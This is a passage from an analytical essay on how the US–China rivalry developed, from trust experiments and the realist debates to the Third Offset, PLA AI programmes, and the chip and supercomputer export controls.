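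The students' choices moved in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, but nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Players also trusted a partner's cooperation more when cooperating put more money at risk. Benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

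Pairs of benign players cooperated far less than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested 18 combinations of stakes and trust, and the model predicts that all benign pairs would cooperate in the second round in 14 of them. Averaged across levels of trust, the cooperation rate was just over 40% at the level of stakes where it was highest. Even when each player had a two-in-three chance of being benign, the rate never rose above 54%. When the chance was one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Contrary to the model's prediction, starting small did not make up for initial distrust.

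Many players seem to have been too pessimistic. Benign players defected in the first round 43% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have earned them more. In one such condition, cooperation was worth an average of 91 cents and defection 65 cents. Those who defected gained less confidence from seeing a partner cooperate, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Since other players in the same position cooperated, Yoder and Haynes attribute the excess caution to the individuals rather than the situation.

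Yoder and Haynes suggest that the same habit of assuming the worst may explain the Trump administration's confidence that China was hostile. This goes beyond their evidence, because the experimenters knew which players were benign and could tell when a pessimistic guess was mistaken, while nobody knows whether China is benign. The game can show that two peaceful states might fail to reassure each other even with a good opportunity, but it can't show that the United States and China were two such states.

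Officials may well reason more carefully than students, in which case reassurance would work better than it did at Purdue. But governments usually judge a rival's behaviour in committees. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when given new information. A Chinese or American concession could therefore fail to change the view of a committee that made up its mind years earlier.

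If initial trust matters as much as the experiment suggests, anything that reduced trust after 2010 could have done lasting damage, which supports critics of US policy. But it would also mean that the modest, reciprocal gestures many of them prefer were less likely to succeed after the Belgrade bombing and the Taiwan crises.

### Striking first

Fear can also lead people to attack someone they have no wish to harm. *War or Peace?* (2017) reports an experiment on this with 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Two players each had thirty seconds to decide whether to press a red button. American players received $14 each if neither pressed it. If one did, that player got $12 and the other got nothing, with no chance to retaliate. Striking made sense only for someone who feared an attack or wanted to hurt the other player. A player certain of being first would earn more on average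 by striking if the chance of an attack was greater than one in seven.

Players knew only each other's nationality, shown by a flag on the screen. Chinese students struck Americans 12 percentage points more often than they struck other Chinese students, and struck Japanese students 20 points more often. They also expected more attacks from foreigners, predicting that 46% of Americans and 34% of other Chinese students would strike them. American students treated all three nationalities almost the same and expected about half of each group to attack.

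Most strikes seem to have been defensive. The researchers later let players who had struck switch to a blue button, which protected them at a small and equal cost to both sides. Among the 150 players who understood the rule, more than half in every country switched. Players also said they would be unlikely to strike someone who could not strike back. The Chinese students attacked Americans mostly because they expected Americans to attack them, which looks much like a security dilemma.

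A second study tested whether the news could change such behaviour. Its 127 American adults each watched one of two short CNN interviews about economic ties with China. In one, former Treasury secretary Hank Paulson presented the ties favourably. In the other, Peter Kiernan, a former partner at Goldman Sachs, presented them as a contest that one side would lose. Participants who watched Kiernan struck Chinese players 13 points more often than Japanese players. Among those who watched Paulson, the gap was 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

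This evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067, when the usual threshold is 0.05). The people assigned to Paulson had also struck less often in a practice game against other Americans before they saw a clip, so part of the difference may have been there from the start. The researchers adjusted for this, but a larger study would be more convincing.

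The clips had a clearer effect on anger about China's rise, which averaged 3.4 on a seven-point scale among Kiernan's viewers and 2.3 among Paulson's. The two groups did not differ reliably in how much they trusted the Chinese people or government. That makes the result harder to reconcile with a pure security dilemma, in which people strike because they distrust the other side's intentions. If anger led some viewers to strike, hostile coverage of trade may cause harm beyond that caused by fear.

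Pressing a button for a few dollars is very different from ordering an attack, which many people would have to approve. The experiment is more informative about public opinion. It suggests that public figures who describe the relationship as a contest may make some listeners more willing to act against people from the other country. American politicians and broadcasters have described it that way much more often since 2017, but the experiment cannot show how much of the national rivalry came from such talk.

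### Careers in Washington

The experts who advise American officials hear a lot of this talk and produce some of it. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, asked whether these experts' profession rewards a hard line on China. In 2023 they surveyed 495 staff and affiliates of American think tanks and similar organisations, about 6% of those they contacted. They then interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals, mostly East Asia specialists.

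In Cerny and Truex's survey, about 86% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of China, but they disagreed about policy. Cerny and Truex weighted the answers to correct for the small number of Republicans. In the group that answered anonymously, 34% thought the United States had to contain China quickly to keep itself and its allies safe, and 43% did not. Only 28% called engagement a failure, 57% supported using American forces to defend Taiwan against an invasion, and 78% favoured cooperation with Beijing on shared concerns. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) also challenges the common view that Americans have agreed about China since the late 2010s.

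Nonetheless, when Cerny and Truex asked about social pressure to take particular positions on China policy, 108 respondents (22%) said that they or their colleagues had felt it. Of the 75 who described what had happened, 60 reported pressure to be more hawkish. Such reports were about twice as common among the quarter of respondents with the least confrontational views (34%) as among the quarter with the most confrontational (16%). They were also more common among women, Asian Americans and Black Americans.

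To test whether career pressure made people sound more hawkish, Cerny and Truex promised half the respondents anonymity and asked the other half to enter their names. Overall, the two groups' answers differed little. Cerny and Truex had expected the strongest effect among junior staff, who have the most to lose, but found none in that group. Named senior respondents expressed colder feelings toward China than anonymous ones, by about five points on a 100-point scale.

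Among the 108 who reported pressure, those who gave their names were a quarter to half a point more hawkish on several five-point questions. That would be a large effect for a survey, but it is uncertain. The question about pressure came at the end, so having to give a name could have influenced who answered yes. Some people, particularly those with friendlier views of China, also quit when asked for their names. That alone could have made the named group look more hawkish, though Cerny and Truex argue that it made the effect look smaller than it was.

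The interviews suggest that outright dishonesty is rare. Most interviewees said they could express their real opinions, but many of the less hawkish ones had learned to open with the Chinese threat before making a moderate argument. Cerny and Truex call this "discourse mirroring". One interviewee compared it to marriage, where it helps to acknowledge a spouse's complaint before disagreeing. Another guessed that colleagues exaggerated their hawkishness by about two points out of ten. Several avoided the word "engagement" when talking to Congress. The hawks interviewed did not describe making similar adjustments for doves.

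Cerny and Truex both identify as Democrats and have publicly taken less confrontational positions, which they acknowledge may have affected whom they could reach. Two of their interviewees recalled that hawks felt marginalised in the years when free trade was in favour. Careers in Washington may therefore benefit from holding whatever view prevails at the time, rather than from hawkishness in particular. That would help to explain why a change in policy lasts once it has happened, but not why it began.

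The study's data come from 2023 and 2024, after the tariffs and the first chip controls, so they offer limited evidence about the pivot. Cerny and Truex cite research by the sociologist David McCourt that connects the turn in expert opinion to Donald Trump's election in 2016, when officials who rejected engagement replaced those who had supported it. If McCourt is right, career pressure did little to produce the 2011 pivot, though it may have discouraged people from reconsidering the policies that came after 2017.

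Pressure of this kind could still contribute to a spiral. Cerny and Truex suspect that American experts overestimate how hawkish their colleagues are, and Chinese analysts, who see mainly the public debate, could easily overestimate it too. American analysts of China may have underestimated Chinese leaders' suspicion, at least in 2012, when Swaine concluded that those leaders probably felt more of it than they were willing to express.

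## Would the rivalry have come anyway?

Distrust and career pressure may keep a rivalry going, but they don't explain how it began. If two powers of this size were bound to become rivals, or if Chinese leaders had chosen rivalry for their own reasons, American restraint would have changed little. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, makes the best-known case that the rivalry was unavoidable.

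### The balance of power

Mearsheimer argues in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that great powers compete because of conditions no government chose. No authority stands above states to protect them, every state has some ability to attack, and none can be sure what another intends, let alone what its future leaders will intend. A state that wants to survive therefore does best to dominate its own region and to stop any other great power from dominating another region, since a power that faces no threat in its own region is free to interfere elsewhere. The United States pushed the European powers out of the Western Hemisphere in the nineteenth century, and in the twentieth it helped defeat four countries that tried to dominate Europe or Asia. Mearsheimer expects China to imitate the United States by trying to push American forces out of the western Pacific, and he expects the United States to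 resist. He thinks a democratic China would behave the same way.

Mearsheimer considers Chinese conduct normal for a great power, but unlike critics who blame American hostility, he thinks Washington's mistake was engagement. In *The Inevitable Rivalry* (2021), he suggests that no country in recent times has made a worse strategic mistake, because engagement made a rival rich. When the Cold War ended, China's income per head was one seventy-fifth of America's. He thinks the United States should then have ended China's favourable trade terms, kept it out of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and strictly controlled exports of advanced technology. In his view, China would still have risen, but later and from further behind. He thinks the pivot amounted to little more than liberal rhetoric and 2,500 Marines, and he dates the real change in American policy to 2017.

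The criticism that Washington provoked China contradicts Mearsheimer's criticism that it accommodated China too much. The first implies that Washington should have accommodated China more, but if Mearsheimer is right, accommodation gave China the means to act on aims it had always had, and more of it would have produced a stronger rival sooner. He holds the United States responsible for much of China's power, but he denies that American firmness made China a threat.

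Mearsheimer's theory does not explain well why the rivalry began when it did. In 2014 he said that he was forecasting the long term, when China would be far stronger, and that Beijing would be making a huge mistake if it picked a fight with the American military so soon. Yet regular Chinese patrols had reached the South China Sea in 2007, when China's economy was about a quarter the size of America's at market exchange rates. The ratio was about 40% in 2010 and just over 60% in 2017. The narrowing gap makes it plausible that trouble would grow over these years, but the theory doesn't specify a ratio at which a rivalry should start, so it would have fitted almost any date.

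American policy is even harder for Mearsheimer to explain. He says that realist logic has guided US foreign policy since the first presidents, but also that liberal illusions led four administrations in a row to ignore that logic and help a potential rival grow. If illusions could override the balance of power for a quarter of a century, ideas matter a good deal, and it is less obvious that these illusions had to give way in 2017. *Twenty Years' Crisis*, a study of how American officials justified economic engagement, finds that they also used an argument in line with structural realism, Mearsheimer's own school of thought. This suggests that realists could look at the same balance of power and recommend trade.

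### The party and its leader

Aaron Friedberg, who worked on national security in Vice President Dick Cheney's office from 2003 to 2005, puts more weight on the kind of government China has. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, a critical review of his book *Getting China Wrong* (2022), quotes its central argument that Washington underestimated the "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness" of the Communist Party, misjudged its resolve to keep power at home, and failed to see how revisionist its aims were abroad. In The Wire China's *Aaron Friedberg on What the U.S. Got Wrong About China* (2022), Friedberg said that both sides now saw themselves in an intense rivalry for the first time, and that "the change has more to do with us rather than with them". This implies that the party had been competing all along and Americans were late to notice. If so, the pivot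 could not have turned a willing partner into an adversary.

The events of 1989 offer good evidence for Friedberg's view of the party's resolve. Steinberg (2020), in *What Went Wrong?*, thinks it quite implausible that harsher American sanctions after the Tiananmen killings would have pushed China toward political reform. Published records of the leadership's deliberations suggest that Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues considered reform a threat to their survival and were willing to risk economic and political isolation to keep control.

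Under Xi, the party tightened that control. In 2013 it sent officials a warning, known as Document No. 9, against Western ideas such as constitutional democracy and a free press. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang, in the far west, detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims. The national legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. The Cato Institute's *US Policy Options Toward China* said the leadership seemed intent on destroying the "one country, two systems" principle it had agreed to for the territory.

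Stationing Marines in Darwin is unlikely to have led to mass detention in Xinjiang, so this evidence counts against the idea that American policy explains China's general direction. It does less to explain the rivalry. After Tiananmen, President George H. W. Bush limited the damage to relations and vetoed an attempt by Congress to take away China's favourable trade terms. Three decades later, Washington put sanctions on Chinese officials over Xinjiang and Hong Kong. The party was repressive in both periods, but American governments had become less willing to overlook repression in a country they now saw as a rival.

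The dates also complicate explanations based on party rule or Xi's leadership. The party has ruled since 1949, which is too long for party rule alone to explain a change in the 2000s. Xi took over in 2012, five years after the surge at sea began and three years after the Hu Jintao speech that Doshi treats as a turning point. His leadership fits the later escalation better. Fingar and Lampton's (2023) account implies that Xi and Trump both contributed. They describe relations as generally peaceful under eight American presidents and four Chinese leaders after 1972, and say relations deteriorated especially after Xi came to power in 2012 and Trump in 2017.

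The party may also be acting more out of fear than ambition. In *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, Scobell and He (2026) argue that Beijing treats the security of the regime and of the country as one thing, and believes that the United States wants to break up China and end party rule. They cite a 2024 Tsinghua University survey in which 87.5% of Chinese respondents thought the American goal was to contain China's development. Almost half thought the United States was trying to subvert China's political system by "peaceful evolution", though about 80% of respondents had a neutral or positive view of American citizens.

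If Scobell and He are right, there was a security dilemma, but a different Asia policy could have done little to relieve it. Obama could have kept the Marines at home, but no president could have convinced the party that a rich and influential democracy posed no danger to one-party rule. Clinton's article had listed support for democracy and human rights among the pivot's aims. The situation resembles what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma. Still, Scobell and He think American policy can make things worse, and they warn that American officials risk a self-fulfilling prophecy if they infer the worst intentions from China's growing capabilities.

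### What China says it wants

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reject the premise that Mearsheimer and Friedberg share. In *What Does China Want?*, they argue that China is a status quo power with limited, long-standing aims, and that its leaders worry mainly about stability at home.

Kang, Wong and Chan drew their evidence from 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, which reprints their introduction, lists the sources as the *People's Daily*, the party's policy magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They used software to trace three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". *What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) reports that the second appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles, and that when Xi uses it he often adds that China does not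 intend to change or replace the United States. Hawkish analysts often quote the same expression as proof of Xi's ambition. In the 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, the main theme was cooperation. A close reading of 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers found no wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules alone.

They also argue from history that China's aims have stayed the same. The Qing dynasty at its height ruled 13 million square kilometres, against about 9.4 million today, and Beijing is not trying to recover most of what it lost. In the 1960s it gave up more than 500 square kilometres to settle its border with North Korea, and it signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. The claim to most of the South China Sea goes back to a map that the previous Chinese government published in 1948. That map had eleven dashes, and the Communists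 removed two in 1957, apparently as a gesture to North Vietnam. If they are right, Mearsheimer's theory, which predicts that ambition grows with power, has failed an important test, because China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

The article drew four critical letters, published together as *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026). Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it attacks American policy. In its 2025 white paper on national security, for instance, Beijing blames "some countries" for trade and technology wars against China. In *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objects that the data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had already argued that the data at least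 show what China wants its own people to believe, but Gruffydd-Jones answers that leaders need not believe what they teach. According to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants* (2026), Doshi complains that Kang and colleagues use evidence selectively and treat silence about an ambition as proof that it doesn't exist.

These objections seriously weaken the textual argument. Few governments announce a plan to dominate their neighbours, so the speeches would probably look much the same whether or not China had one. Pekingnology, a newsletter sympathetic to the article, replies that a message drilled into schoolchildren and party members becomes hard to contradict. That is a fair point, but the party controls the schools and the newspapers and has changed its messages before.

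The border settlements are better evidence, because China had to give something up to reach them. But all those mentioned date from 2000 or earlier, when China was much weaker, so they cannot show how a strong China treats its neighbours. Denny Roy, writing in Asia Times, accepts that most of the claims are old, but he thinks it matters more that China under Xi enforces them more aggressively, with bases on artificial islands and more pressure on Taiwan. Chubb's count of coercive acts supports this. Roy adds that a preoccupation with domestic security can itself lead to war, as it may have done in 1950, when Mao entered the Korean War partly because he feared the political effect of an American ally on the border.

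If Kang and colleagues are even partly right, American governments had more choice than Mearsheimer or Friedberg allows. A state with fixed and limited aims can be left alone on most subjects, and a large build-up against it wastes money and frightens it needlessly. But their argument doesn't support the claim that US policy made China hostile, because they find no great change in China's aims that American policy could have caused. In their account, American officials mistook China for a revisionist power and built a policy to fight it. They also say China will not compromise on Taiwan, which is one of its limited aims. The United States has sold arms to Taiwan for decades, so a serious quarrel could have arisen there even if China wanted nothing else.

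### Jobs and business in the United States

Some causes of the American turn had little to do with the balance of power in Asia. US manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. Economists including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 million to 2.4 million American jobs, in manufacturing and elsewhere, from 1999 to 2011. The losses were concentrated in particular towns, many of which had not recovered years later.

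It is less certain how much of this followed from China's entry into the WTO in 2001. Steinberg notes that manufacturing employment was already falling, and that American imports from China had grown faster in the fifteen years before entry than in the fifteen years after, though from a much lower base. Obama's tariffs on Chinese tyres mostly led Americans to buy tyres from other countries at higher prices. But voters and politicians blamed China. In a later analysis, Autor and three colleagues estimated that if Chinese import competition had grown half as fast, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Clinton in 2016, and she would have won. The election was so close that many other things could also have changed the result, so the estimate shows only that trade with China may have been one of several factors large enough to decide it.

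American companies had once protected the relationship with China. In 2000 they lobbied for permanent normal trade terms in what the head of the US Chamber of Commerce called a "nonstop lobbying blitz". By January 2017, 81% of the members who answered a survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China said that foreign businesses were less welcome there than before. They complained of stolen technology and of rules that favoured local competitors. Their disappointment depended partly on their industry. A study by Yeling Tan and Christina Davis, summarised in the Fairbank Center's *Foreign Relations and Security*, compared Chinese state-owned and private firms from 1993 to 2012. Both became more commercial after China joined the WTO, but industrial policy shielded strategic state companies from the pressure to change. Foreign firms in those protected sectors had the most to complain about,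 and when the tariffs came in 2018, American companies defended China less energetically than they had in 2000.

Many Americans also appear to dislike trade that benefits a competitor, even when the United States gains. In a survey experiment, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) varied which country won or lost jobs under a trade policy. People who saw trade as a contest between nations preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner over one that helped both. This is consistent with the experiment with CNN interviews. If such attitudes are common, a fast-growing China would have faced American resentment even if its navy had been modest.

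Of these explanations, the economic one best fits the timing on the American side. Most of the job losses came in the 2000s, and deLisle and Goldstein (2021), in *After Engagement*, date the first attacks on engagement as a naive failure to Obama's presidency, after which bipartisan support for it gave way. The economic explanation accounts well for the 2018 tariffs but poorly for the alliance-building in Asia, which began before resentment over the job losses had much influence. Steinberg suggests that the real question may be whether the United States should have done more to retrain workers and help industries adjust, which would place the blame outside China policy.

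### Decisions that could have gone otherwise

Johnston (2019), in *Failure of Engagement*, complains that opponents of engagement ignore alternative histories just as plausible as the one they prefer. Opponents of the pivot should consider such alternatives too. Johnston also thinks critics have simplified the aims of engagement. According to WITA's *Matters of Record*, he showed that Clinton administration officials were usually careful about how far they said engagement could make China democratic. Mearsheimer quotes contrary statements, such as George H. W. Bush's remark that commercial incentives made the move to democracy "inexorable". Steinberg sides with Johnston, arguing that officials hoped for liberalisation but supported China's growth because they thought a weak and insecure China would be at least as dangerous as a strong one.

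The first decision that could have gone differently was the trade agreement of November 1999. The Clinton administration had rejected a Chinese offer that April, publicly humiliating Premier Zhu Rongji, yet China still resumed negotiations. Steinberg therefore thinks Washington could almost certainly have got somewhat better terms by waiting, perhaps including stronger safeguards against import surges. Some towns might have lost fewer jobs, or lost them more slowly, and the politics of 2016 might have been a little less bitter. But deeper reform could have made Chinese industry more competitive and left American manufacturing worse off.

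Blocking China's entry to the WTO altogether was much less realistic, because allies such as Japan and Germany wanted access to the Chinese market. If it had succeeded, Beijing would have taken it as proof of containment, and Washington would have lost the leverage it used to bring Taiwan in at the same time. In CSIS's *Evaluating U.S. Engagement with China*, Friedberg concedes that without engagement China might be more aggressive today, though also weaker. Mearsheimer would presumably accept a more aggressive China if it were weaker, but someone trying to avoid a rivalry would not.

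The second decision is the American response at Scarborough Shoal in 2012. The United States helped arrange a mutual withdrawal, but only the Philippine ships left. It could have sent its own ships or declined to mediate. Steinberg finds it plausible that China would have backed down, since it has generally avoided direct clashes with American forces. Xi might then have thought longer before building on the Spratly reefs. But China also backed down in 1996, when American carriers sailed toward Taiwan, and some analysts think that experience made its leaders more determined to match the United States. A success in 2012 could have brought a few quieter years but also a faster Chinese build-up.

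Both of these alternatives are tougher than what Washington did, and only a gentler one could support the claim that Washington's error was provoking China. The Obama administration had tried a gentler approach. In November 2009, Obama and Hu Jintao issued a joint statement calling respect for each other's core interests "extremely important", and the quarrels of 2010 followed within months. Steinberg, then deputy secretary of state, blames the quarrels on Hu's weak leadership and a belief in Beijing that the financial crisis had put the United States in permanent decline. He admits that this may sound self-serving. The statement was a weak test of a gentler policy, because it committed Washington to very little and the administration announced an arms sale to Taiwan two months later.

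The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued for a grand bargain that would accommodate China over Taiwan, but Congress has consistently supported Taiwan, so no president from Bush to Biden could easily have delivered one. Ross's more modest proposal, to keep the naval balance but leave out the new commitments in Korea and Vietnam, was feasible. It would probably have preserved some cooperation over North Korea and given Beijing one less grievance. But China already had its patrol fleet, and when Washington did step back in 2012 and 2013, China's conduct at sea softened for only a few months.

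The 2018 tariffs are the choice most likely to have changed the relationship. Trump won the three decisive states in 2016 by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, and few of his rivals shared his personal belief in tariffs on this scale. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018) argues that a dramatic shift was coming no matter who won. That is probably right about dropping engagement as a slogan and tightening the rules on Chinese investment. But a Clinton administration would more likely have joined allies in bringing cases against particular Chinese practices than taxed most of what the United States bought from China. Beijing would have resented that too, and the disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea would have continued, but Chinese leaders would have had less reason to believe that Washington wanted to stop China's economy from growing.

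## How did the rivalry reach AI?

By the time the Trump administration imposed its tariffs in 2018, both governments already treated AI as a strategic technology. The Pentagon had turned to it in 2014 to keep its lead over China and Russia, and in July 2017 China's State Council announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The rivalry could have led to this by a military route, in which each side's armed forces adopted AI in response to the other's, or by an industrial route, in which American spying and export restrictions convinced Beijing that it could not rely on American technology. There is evidence for both, but several of the steps along the way were not responses to anything the other government had done.

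### Missiles and the Third Offset

In November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched an effort to preserve American military dominance with new technologies, including robotics, autonomous systems and big data, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). Officials called the effort the Third Offset Strategy. Its chief architect was Hagel's deputy, Robert Work. He explained the name in a speech two months later, transcribed in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015).

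An offset makes up for an enemy's advantage without matching it. In the early 1950s President Eisenhower estimated that the West would need 92 divisions to have any chance of holding back 175 Soviet ones. The West could not afford that many, so he relied on nuclear weapons. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had built up its own nuclear forces, and the Pentagon developed conventional weapons accurate enough to destroy tank columns far behind the front. The United States used those weapons against Iraq's army in 1991, and the PLA then began building missiles to keep American forces at a distance.

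Work argued that potential rivals had studied American forces during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and found ways to counter them. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he described three problems. Most American forces would start a war far from the fighting. China and Russia could link sensors, commanders and guided missiles into "battle networks" nearly as good as America's. They had also spent heavily on ways to take America's networks apart. On the advice of a board of outside scientists, the Pentagon planned to add AI and autonomous systems to its own networks. Machines would sort and share what the sensors detected, and a human operator would step in to make decisions, so that American forces could act sooner than an enemy expected.

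The Third Offset was therefore a response to real Chinese weapons, though also to Russian ones. Work gave his speech less than a year after Russia annexed Crimea. The Pentagon wanted a new advantage because of these weapons, but it looked to AI because the technology was improving anyway. Work said that companies, not government laboratories, were driving progress in AI, robotics and big data.

Critics of US policy can still count the offset strategy as an American choice made after 2010. In June 2015 Work called China an "enduring and very difficult military challenge", though he denied that the two countries were doomed to open hostility (Pellerin, 2015, *Work: Institute to Help U.S. Meet China Aerospace Challenge*). By December 2016 he was saying that the strategy focused entirely on deterring Russia and China (Pellerin, 2016, *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says*).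 Officials had earlier insisted that AirSea Battle was not about China, but Work named China openly.

CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), by Work and Greg Grant, argued that China had its own offset strategy. The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) notes that they recast the Third Offset as a way to disrupt this Chinese effort, which had been under way for thirty years. The old argument over which country provoked the other therefore extends to military AI.

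In another interview, *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), Work also said that war with guided missiles favours the attacker, because whichever side first destroys the other's networks and command posts gains an advantage that compounds. In Jervis's terms, offence has the advantage. If Work is right, a faster American network will alarm China, and Chinese missiles that outrange American ones will alarm the United States, even if each side wants them only for deterrence.

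### What the PLA took from American programmes

PLA doctrine divides modernisation into three overlapping phases, which CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* lists as mechanisation, "informatization" and "intelligentization". Informatization means using information technology to guide weapons and direct forces. In "intelligentized" warfare, AI would be as important as information technology is now.

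Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, concluded from Chinese plans, military journals and technical papers that close study of American programmes had shaped this thinking. PLA researchers followed the Third Offset from the start. They analysed Deep Green, a Pentagon project of the mid-2000s that tried to help commanders foresee the results of their decisions. They also borrowed the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, and one "on the loop", who only supervises. The distinction appears in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones.

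PLA writers watched so closely because their forces had fallen behind in information technology, and they feared that AI would open another "generational gap". Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that the Chinese military revised its modernisation plans after the Third Offset announcement and invested more in AI. In October 2017 Xi told the party congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization.

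The evidence of a reaction is stronger for this step than for any other from the rivalry to AI, but it has limits. Articles in military journals show what officers were reading, but not why their superiors approved a budget. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI in 2017, and much of what she found was distinctively Chinese. The PLA was more interested than the Pentagon in using AI to help senior commanders make decisions, perhaps because its senior commanders did not trust their subordinates. Its interest in drone swarms that could overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences continued the search it had begun in the 1990s for weapons against American weak points.

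In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, Kania writes that American concepts "intensified" China's efforts, and she traces Chinese state funding for AI research to the late 1980s. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania, 2020), she adds that the weapons China advertised as autonomous or intelligent built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. The PLA would probably have adopted AI even without the Third Offset, but later and with less urgency.

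Kania's Hoover essay describes all this as part of a worsening security dilemma. AI often improves a weapon in ways that an observer cannot see. In May 2018 a Chinese state company flew 200 fixed-wing drones together, and another firm set a world record with 1,374, but counting drones doesn't reveal how much they can decide for themselves. Kania expects such uncertainty to make each side overestimate the other and spend more. Outsiders also can't tell whether software will serve an attack or a defence, and Jervis thought that being able to tell the two apart mattered most for safety.

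### Military programmes in 2026

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, finds that the PLA has made AI a priority but that nobody can accurately measure how much AI its forces use. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. Such displays are weak evidence that the equipment works, because governments choose what to show at parades.

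American programmes are easier to follow, and some clearly concern China. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, presented it as an answer to the PLA's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

The newest and largest American initiative has a different justification. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he based the case for it on advances in drone warfare and especially on Ukraine, which he thought showed the need for a system that can adapt quickly. Each service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries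 discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

The Pentagon plans for its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command also needs legislation from Congress, though according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if none came. The memo defines the mission partly as "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones.

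American planners surely have China in mind too, since it is the rival best able to mass-produce drones. But any large military would have drawn lessons from Ukraine, including those of countries on good terms with each other. The pattern of action and reaction was fairly clear between 2014 and 2017, but it is harder to see in 2026 because both militaries are also learning from other countries' wars.

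### Snowden, chips and supercomputers

The industrial route began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents to journalists on how the agency collected data from American technology companies. In Hong Kong, he said that the NSA had also hacked Chinese mobile phone companies and Tsinghua University in Beijing. In March 2014, newspapers reported from his documents that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment.

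Chinese state media portrayed Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and other American suppliers as a danger to national security, and in February 2014 Xi took charge of a new party group on cybersecurity. The central government's list of approved purchases included 60 products from Cisco, a network equipment maker, in 2012 and none by late 2014. Chinese manufacturers gained most of the new places on the list, so protectionism may also have played a part, and the disclosures gave people who already wanted to buy Chinese products a much better argument.

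This was a reaction to American spying, but it had little to do with the pivot. The NSA had also spied on allies, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. The US would probably have spied on China even without a quarrel in Asia.

In June 2014, a year after Snowden's first disclosures, the State Council issued a plan to build up China's chip industry. It also set up a national investment fund, which had raised more than $20 billion by the time Ding wrote. One motive was security, and another was the cost of imported chips, on which China was spending over $200 billion a year, about as much as on crude oil. The government had already backed a large chip factory in Shanghai in the 1990s. Ding also describes a 2006 science plan, with about 500 billion yuan in long-term funding, that made chip manufacturing one of sixteen "megaprojects". Beijing had therefore chosen the goal long before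 Snowden's disclosures, though the funding grew considerably after 2013.

The US government then acted more directly by refusing Intel a licence to supply processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, a supercomputer designed by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Tianhe-2 already used Intel processors and had become the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013. In February 2015 the Commerce Department also added the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres to its list of restricted buyers, saying it believed that China used Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine in work on nuclear explosives.

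The university replaced the missing Intel chips with processors of its own design. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the world ranking. It ran entirely on Chinese processors and was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. The designers of the Sunway processors had already used an earlier generation of them in a supercomputer completed in 2011, so the refusal cannot have started their work, although people often cite TaihuLight as proof that the refusal backfired. The refusal confirmed that Washington could cut off a Chinese project whenever it saw a military use. It had little to do with AI, and its stated purpose was the older one of hindering nuclear weapons work.

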